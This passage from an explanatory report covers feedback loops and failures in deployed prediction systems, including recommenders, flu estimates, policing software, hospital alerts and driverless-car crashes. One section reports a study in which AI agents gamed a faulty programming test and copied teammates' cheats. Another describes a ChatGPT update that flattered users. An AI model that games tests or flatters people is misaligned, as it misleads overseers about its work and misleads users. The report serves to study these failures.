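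In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people to separate the two influences on YouTube. They chose 125 users, most of them viewers of far-right videos, from a large American panel. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos the user had watched, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose sidebar videos at random, and the last chose homepage videos at random.

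The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that followed the real user. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It barely changed over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations gradually led viewers toward extremes. Earlier studies had also used bots that followed recommendations, and some found ideologically biased recommendations. They could not show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more partisan, because they did not compare the bots' viewing with what a similar user would have watched otherwise.

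Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjusted when a user's viewing changed. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar no longer reflected the earlier viewing. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage further but did not affect the sidebar. This resembles the self-correcting feature loop in Pagan and colleagues' simulation.

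The same simulation also contained a loop in which seeing an item raised users' interest in it, which polarised them. The YouTube experiment could not detect such a loop because bots have no tastes to change. Years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped the real users' tastes, and the 60 videos on their actual path probably included some that YouTube had recommended. That path is therefore not a pure measure of what people would choose for themselves.

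The experiment is also consistent with the finding by Chaney and colleagues, in simulation, that recommenders made users too much alike. A system that draws heavy partisans toward moderate videos could have that effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how partisan the videos were, not how similar users became, and a few days of bot viewing could not show what happens as YouTube retrains its system on everyone's behaviour. They also limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less harmful content. They ran the bots in early 2023, and the viewing histories they used came only from desktop computers.

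### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, can form a feedback loop without retraining. When agents work in a team, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The first 14 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

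Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made its program return the test's wrong answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

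When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Even in the first round, when this record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among lone agents who were given that sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 among agents in teams who were not.

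Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the problems, because the teams had produced the records themselves and a problem on which nobody had yet cheated was probably harder to cheat on. Vaid therefore also ran an experiment in which he fixed the number of accepted cheats in the record.

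| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example still had a large effect, though for gpt-5.6-luna the increase started from 44% rather than 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models' ranking may depend on the task. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

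Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat itself shows agents a method that works. The evidence supports both. Copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading while other agents could still read them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

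The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the check had already accepted it.

The cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the text in the model's context. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they inserted errors into a model's earlier answers.

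Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to track how cheating spread over several rounds. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap is weaker evidence of cause than the results of the experiments with a fixed record, because Vaid chose only where the cheating began, not which agents later had cheating neighbours.

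However, the loop did not start on a second problem. Each network again had a planted cheater, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

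## Records of deployed systems over time

The experiments lasted minutes for judging faces, days for watching videos and months for patrols. Systems in ordinary use run for years, long enough to reveal a small but steady error. But they seldom have a comparison group, so a record can show that a system went wrong without showing which of several explanations is correct.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google built it to match figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, which typically published them two weeks late. By early 2013 the system's estimates were more than double the CDC's.

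Flu Trends had been overestimating long before that winter's error made the news. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. If each estimate had been equally likely to be too high or too low, about 54 would have been too high. Each week's error also helped to predict the next week's, and the errors varied with the time of year, so they could be corrected. Flu Trends missed the CDC's figure by 0.49 percentage points on average, while a simple projection from the CDC's own past figures missed by 0.31. Combining the two and adjusting for Flu Trends' recent errors reduced the average miss to 0.23.

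The original design was partly at fault. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points to find the best matches, and with so many candidates, some will match by coincidence. The engineers removed obvious coincidences, such as searches about high school basketball, whose season also falls in winter. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual flu season, so it had apparently been detecting winter as well as flu. Google revised the system that year, and the revised version produced the long run of overestimates.

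Most commentators blamed the news. Alarming coverage in the winter of 2012–13 could have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, a reply to fellow researchers, stressed that not every project based on big data has the problems of Google Flu Trends. They accepted that news coverage might have contributed to those problems, but it could not explain more than two years of overestimates. The revised version had also coped with earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google's engineers may have had data from those scares when they revised it.)

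Lazer and colleagues thought Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011, two months before the run began, Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Someone with a cough might therefore go on to search for flu, and Flu Trends would count the extra search as a sign of illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. But Google never published the 45 search terms the system used, so outsiders could not check whether those searches were among them.

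On this account there was no feedback loop, because the flu estimates did not change the search engine. Fybish and Susnjak call drift exogenous if its causes lie outside the model and endogenous if the model's predictions cause it. By that definition the drift was exogenous, even though Google ran both the search engine and the flu estimates. The news explanation could involve a loop, if reports of Google's high estimates frightened more people into searching.

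### Crime forecasts that nobody followed

A crime forecast is harder to check than a flu estimate because, when no crime occurs in a marked square, either the forecast was wrong or a patrol prevented the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a way around this problem using patrol logs. Of 38 jurisdictions that had used PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied logs covering a long enough period.

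The software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between February 25 and December 18, 2018, or 80 a day. Each was for a type of crime, a police shift and a square about 500 feet across. The Markup discarded the 129 predictions that coincided with a patrol and compared the rest with crime reports. Fewer than 100, or less than half a percent, came true. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

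Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types, so even if the software had predicted every one, with one prediction for each, about 1.4% of its predictions would have come true. It predicted 34 of the 336, or 10%. The Markup considered this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, though it gave no figure for how well randomly chosen squares would have done.

Plainfield officials said that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the 129 overlaps were coincidences. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) notes an endorsement on the company's website in which a former Plainfield sergeant described training more than 100 officers to patrol the marked squares. The logs fit the officials' account better, since officers visited only about one in 200 predicted locations. If the forecasts did not affect patrols, they could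 not have changed the crime records, so Plainfield provides an unusually clean test of the software's accuracy but no evidence about runaway feedback loops.

The visited squares also do not show whether patrols deterred crime. Officers visited 81 of the squares marked for robbery, assault or burglary, and no matching crime followed. But even if the predictions for these squares had been correct as often as those for the unvisited squares, the expected number of matching crimes would have been well below one.

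The Markup's method would work less well in a city whose police followed the forecasts. If officers went to the most dangerous squares first, discarding those squares would leave only the less promising forecasts to test, which is another case of selective labels. Plainfield's crime reports also did not record whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident. This matters because Jabri's results suggest that the two kinds of report can push a feedback loop in opposite directions.

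### Hospital alerts that prevent what they predict

Hospitals usually act on their predictions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues pointed out that a model that helps patients can then score worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a program that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, so that doctors can give fluids and hydrocortisone in time.

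Suppose, using invented figures, that the program flags 100 of 1,000 such patients, and that 60 of those 100 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. Another 30 cases occur among the 900 patients it does not flag. If doctors prevent 40 of the 60 cases, the program's measured accuracy falls even though the program is as good as before. The share of alerts that prove correct drops from 60% to 20%, and the share of all cases that the program catches drops from 67% (60 of 90) to 40% (20 of 50).

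Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction:

true precision = observed precision − (change in overall rate caused by the alerts) / (share of patients flagged)

Precision here means the share of alerts that are correct. In the example, the alerts cut the overall rate by 4 percentage points and flagged 10% of patients, so the corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.60. The correction worked well in simulations by Ansari and colleagues, where the apparent precision could be about 65% too low. But the hospital needs a separate estimate of how many cases the alerts prevented. That estimate assumes the hospital knows everything that affected both who received treatment and how they fared, which Ansari and colleagues concede nobody can test.

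*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a program at Stanford Hospital that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score predicts whether the patient will need a rapid response team or intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die. A score of 65 triggers an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who meet and work through a checklist. Patients just below and just above 65 are almost equally ill, but only the second group triggers alerts, so comparing them isolates the alert's effect. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Gallo and colleagues found that the alert reduced escalations of care near the threshold. An ordinary accuracy check would treat the missing escalations as prediction errors. However, sending someone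 to intensive care is partly a staff decision, so the drop may reflect different decisions as well as healthier patients.

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. The hospital system Michigan Medicine used one to learn whether a newer risk score from the software company Epic predicted unplanned readmissions better than LACE, the index it already used. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, analysed data on 1,518 patients. A random 58% were assigned to receive a check-in phone call after discharge, an existing service meant to prevent readmissions. The results for patients without calls show how well each score predicts readmission when nobody intervenes. Averaging in the other patients' results can make a score look less accurate because it ranks highly the people whom the calls help most.

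But leaving out everyone in the call group discards more than half of the data, and the two scores differed only modestly. The hospital would have needed a trial of more than 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage from the uncalled patients alone. Chen and colleagues did it with 200 by reweighting the called patients to resemble those who would, or would not, have returned without a call. This method depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the calls' effect.

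Hospital data can change for reasons unrelated to the model. COVID-19 drove up sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* traced shifts at one hospital to changes in the number of two kinds of blood test its staff performed. But upgrading to a more sensitive heart test caused no shift at two other hospitals.

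Drift may also not show up in the usual measure of performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the start, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rates. The review attributes this to changes in how common the injury was and in how it related to the models' inputs. Effective alerts could cause both kinds of change.

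### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on April 28 because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

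In the relevant stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

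A hypothetical example shows how several changes that each seem harmless can do this. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the frank answer scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
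| 25% | 0.75 | 0.68 | Frank |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | Flattering |

OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them. Two changes that each shifted a quarter of the weight would pass such tests, but together they would reverse the result. OpenAI's explanation for the flattery is still tentative. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal. It had also seen users' stored memories make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

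The update passed its checks because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI's automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The company then gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The comparison was sound, but its main measure was close to the signal newly added to training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers, who had not been asked to look for flattery, thought the model felt "slightly off".

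OpenAI reversed the decision after two days of wider use. It changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on the Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, consider an early trial for volunteers and publish known limitations with each update.

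OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The later experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports that explanation, since a thumbs-up records people's preference for flattery but not the conflicts that flattery leaves unrepaired.

OpenAI misinterpreted its users' approval as a sign that the model served them well. That error could have started a runaway feedback loop if the company had trained its next model on ratings of the flattering one. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days and did not report any such training. Its account also includes no figure for how much flattery increased, so it can't serve as a baseline for judging later models.

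### Three causes of the same record

A hospital's score might predict that 20% of a group of patients will be readmitted when only 14% are. The score may have been too high from the start, a new drug may have made everybody healthier, or the score may prompt phone calls that keep patients well. A file that contains only predictions and outcomes looks the same in all three cases, so no analysis of it can reveal the cause. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

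The right remedy depends on the cause. The hospital should lower its predictions in the first two cases, but doing so in the third could end the calls for the patients who need them.

Three kinds of additional record can separate the causes.

| Record | Score wrong from the start | Outside change | Effect of the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial period in which staff cannot see the score | Error already present | No error until the change | No error |
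| Random patients whom the hospital does not call, after launch | Error | Error | No error |
| Sites that launch on different dates | Error from each site's first predictions, even before calls can take effect | Error at all sites at about the same time | Error at each site after its own launch |

Decision logs make all of these comparisons more informative. A useful log records what the system predicted, which version made the prediction, whether anyone saw it and what they did next. Plainfield's patrol logs ruled out a feedback loop because they showed that almost nobody had acted on the predictions. When staff do act, a log records the intervention but not what would have happened without it. Colacci planned to address this for CHARTwatch, a hospital alert for deteriorating patients, by surveying staff and reviewing charts after 100 consecutive alerts to judge how often the alerts had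 prevented harm.

A silent trial, in which a model runs without staff seeing its output, needs a fair comparison period. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined a model whose output was hidden from staff until August 2024. In the four months after staff could see it, unadjusted figures for deaths, long stays, antibiotic use and sepsis were all lower than before. But those months ran from late August to late December, while the earlier period included a full winter, so the season could explain part of the difference.

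Comparison with sites that lack the system helps to remove such outside influences. The review that reported the Stanford result also describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after CHARTwatch was introduced. But when they subtracted the change in a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Random holdouts give the most direct answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding an alert becomes ethically difficult once staff rely on it. Comparing patients on either side of a threshold, as at Stanford, avoids this problem. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends that comparison to models that hospitals update during use, where one patient's outcome can affect the next patient's treatment. The comparison works only if staff cannot manipulate scores to move patients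 across the threshold. It also measures the effect of crossing the threshold, not the effect on patients far above it.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for use before a model exists. In ordinary records, people predicted to do worse usually do worse whether or not the predictions affect their outcomes, because the predictions reflect real differences between people. The test therefore assigns yes-or-no predictions at random and checks whether outcomes differ. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) applies a similar test to a continuous stream of cases. It gives different groups fixed predictions, then swaps the predictions after a set time.

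Such tests may need a great many cases. If a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

for the usual 5% significance level. If the prediction changes the rate from 20% to 10%, N is about 98. If it changes the rate from 20% to 19%, N is about 12,000. Even these numbers are optimistic, because a test of exactly that size would detect the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many cases. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it would find nothing if they helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally.

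Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. A hospital with 1,000 patients in each group could not reliably detect a one-point effect, although an effect that small could grow in a runaway loop.

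## Official inquiries into crashes, weapons accidents and a market collapse

A driverless car's logs are far more detailed than a hospital's records, which rarely show why a prediction failed. The logs record what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what the car did next, often to a hundredth of a second, so investigators can find the step where a misreading began.

### Tempe, 2018

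At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors were working, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

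| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
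| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. It usually assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects it classified as unknown, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

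Both defaults therefore led the software to underestimate the danger, since neither a stationary object in the next lane nor a bicycle riding along that lane threatens the car. The woman was walking steadily toward the car's lane, but the software could have detected this only by comparing her positions over time.

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have avoided the crash without exceeding the software's braking limits. The NTSB puts the car about 243 feet from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds, which leaves roughly 158 feet at 2.6 seconds. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed just under 140 feet to stop.

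The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an unavoidable impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

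WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The full report specifies that the software gave pedestrians no goal if they were away from a crosswalk. If it continuously recognised them as pedestrians, it could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

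The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, because an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one and switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. These human failures explain why nobody corrected the software's misreading, which arose because the software discarded an object's history when its label changed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep that history.

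### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

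Exponent found no failed sensor or software fault. The car tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided, 2.9 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. As the pedestrian tumbled, the car recognised her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her because something was occupying the road ahead.

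The software then made a more consequential error by classifying the collision as a side impact, when the woman was in front of the car. To determine which side of the car had been hit, it used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. The car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the rules required the car to pull over and stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane and need not have moved, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map. About a twentieth of a second after coming to rest, the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the woman's body resisted its movement, so that one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the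 car.

The Cruise error came partly from bad data, because the map was mislabelled. The side-impact reading is closer to an error on clean data, since the sensors registered the leg correctly but the software inferred the wrong position for the rest of the woman's body. The Cruise case also differs from the error in Tempe. Exponent concluded that the changing labels had not contributed to the dragging, because Cruise's collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a person.

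In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) disputes how much the first impact excuses the car. Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the woman. But it also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The two findings are compatible because no human reacts that fast, but a computer might. Koopman objects that the car did not show the superhuman reactions the industry advertises.

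Koopman also points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. She did clear the lane in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving again, because the woman had been hit a few feet away and then disappeared from tracking. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

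Even careful accounts of the crash disagree. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and accelerated anyway. In Koopman's timeline, the car predicted 7.7 seconds ahead that the woman would cross its lane, but predicted an imminent collision only 0.41 seconds ahead. The accounts therefore differ on whether the car failed to act on a correct forecast or made the forecast too late.

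The inquiry was also less independent than the Tempe one. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety practices from their reviews.

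### Two collisions with one pickup

A single crash cannot establish that an error is systematic, but two crashes in Phoenix on December 11, 2023, came close to being a repeat experiment. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company, hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

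Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a mismatch between the directions of the pickup and the truck towing it, which led Waymo's software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. Nobody was hurt. The mismatch lasted throughout the tow, so watching the pickup for longer would not have averaged out the error.

Suppose that one driver in a hundred fails in a scene like this. Two human drivers whose mistakes are independent will both fail once in 10,000 such encounters. Two cars with identical software will fail together almost once in a hundred when they meet nearly the same scene. The shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo began to update its fleet nine days after the collisions and finished in mid-January. The resulting recall was its first. It covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2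 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024).

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV called the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety. They had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident on another freeway, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

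Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Three cars in one closure, after earlier similar incidents, fit the definition of a systematic error. No public reconstruction yet explains what went wrong inside the cars. They may have failed to detect the cones, detected them but misjudged which lanes were closed, or followed an outdated map. Each fault would need a different repair, and the recurrence after May suggests that the first repair missed at least part of the cause.

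### Types and rates of driverless crashes

Cummings sorted the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories, using reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator.

| Category | Share of crashes | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver behind runs into it |
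| Unexpected action by others | 33% | The car copes badly with something another road user does, as in the Cruise crash |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate, or drives into a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for instance around a cyclist |

Developers had anticipated only the two smallest categories, which made up 17% of the crashes. The others emerged once the cars were on real roads. The word "possible" in the first category matters because nobody knows what causes these detections. Some evidence points to shadows, and Cummings suggests that a low sun may also contribute. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was meant to suppress the same kind of error, but it made the opposite error worse.

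Cummings finds it worrying that half of driverless cars' crashes involve another vehicle hitting them from behind, while rear-end collisions make up about 30% of crashes between human drivers. But the share of rear-end collisions can rise because other kinds of crash have become rarer.

Over the same distance, however, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. An earlier Waymo count of 544 fewer crashes was also an 82% reduction.

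*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found nearly the same reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

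Cummings's 50% is more worrying where driverless cars reduce crashes by less. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them, driverless cars with 68% fewer crashes, half of them from behind, would be hit from behind 16 times. With San Francisco's 35% reduction, they would be hit from behind about 33 times, slightly more often than human drivers. Most of the crashes Cummings categorized happened in San Francisco, although they involved several companies. False detections could plausibly have cancelled driverless cars' advantage in rear-end crashes in that city.

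Cummings also rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help every company's cars through difficult situations. That is a fair objection to treating the 82% as a measure of the software, but passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the whole service, including the remote staff. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars are limited to urban roads that their makers have mapped in advance.

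The DMV's order and Waymo's safety record are compatible, because a car with a low average crash rate can still have a serious systematic error. If one mile in a thousand runs through roadworks and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate rises by only about 10%, and an 82% reduction in crashes would become an 80% reduction.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

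On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the inquiry found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, described how these faults combined.

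The Patriot's computer classified incoming objects by flight profile and other characteristics. The descending Tornado matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

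Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio challenges. The battery challenged the Tornado and received no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power. The battery had not loaded a second set of codes that might have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

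The crew made the decision to fire, in what they believed was self-defence. They had seen a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on general threats and taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but it had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

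The Patriot crew acted before the arrival of later evidence that would probably have corrected the label. In Tempe, the software received such evidence but discarded it each time it assigned a new label.

The rarity of missile attacks also mattered. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in the campaign among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose a classifier recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms along with nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust every alarm would be misinterpreting the output by taking the classifier's low error rate to mean that each alarm was almost certainly right.

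Written rules can spread an error across a force as readily as a learned model can. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, the Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Small Wars Journal therefore draws too sharp a contrast between the Tornado accident, which it treats as a failure of one battery, and future AI models that could repeat an error wherever they run.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

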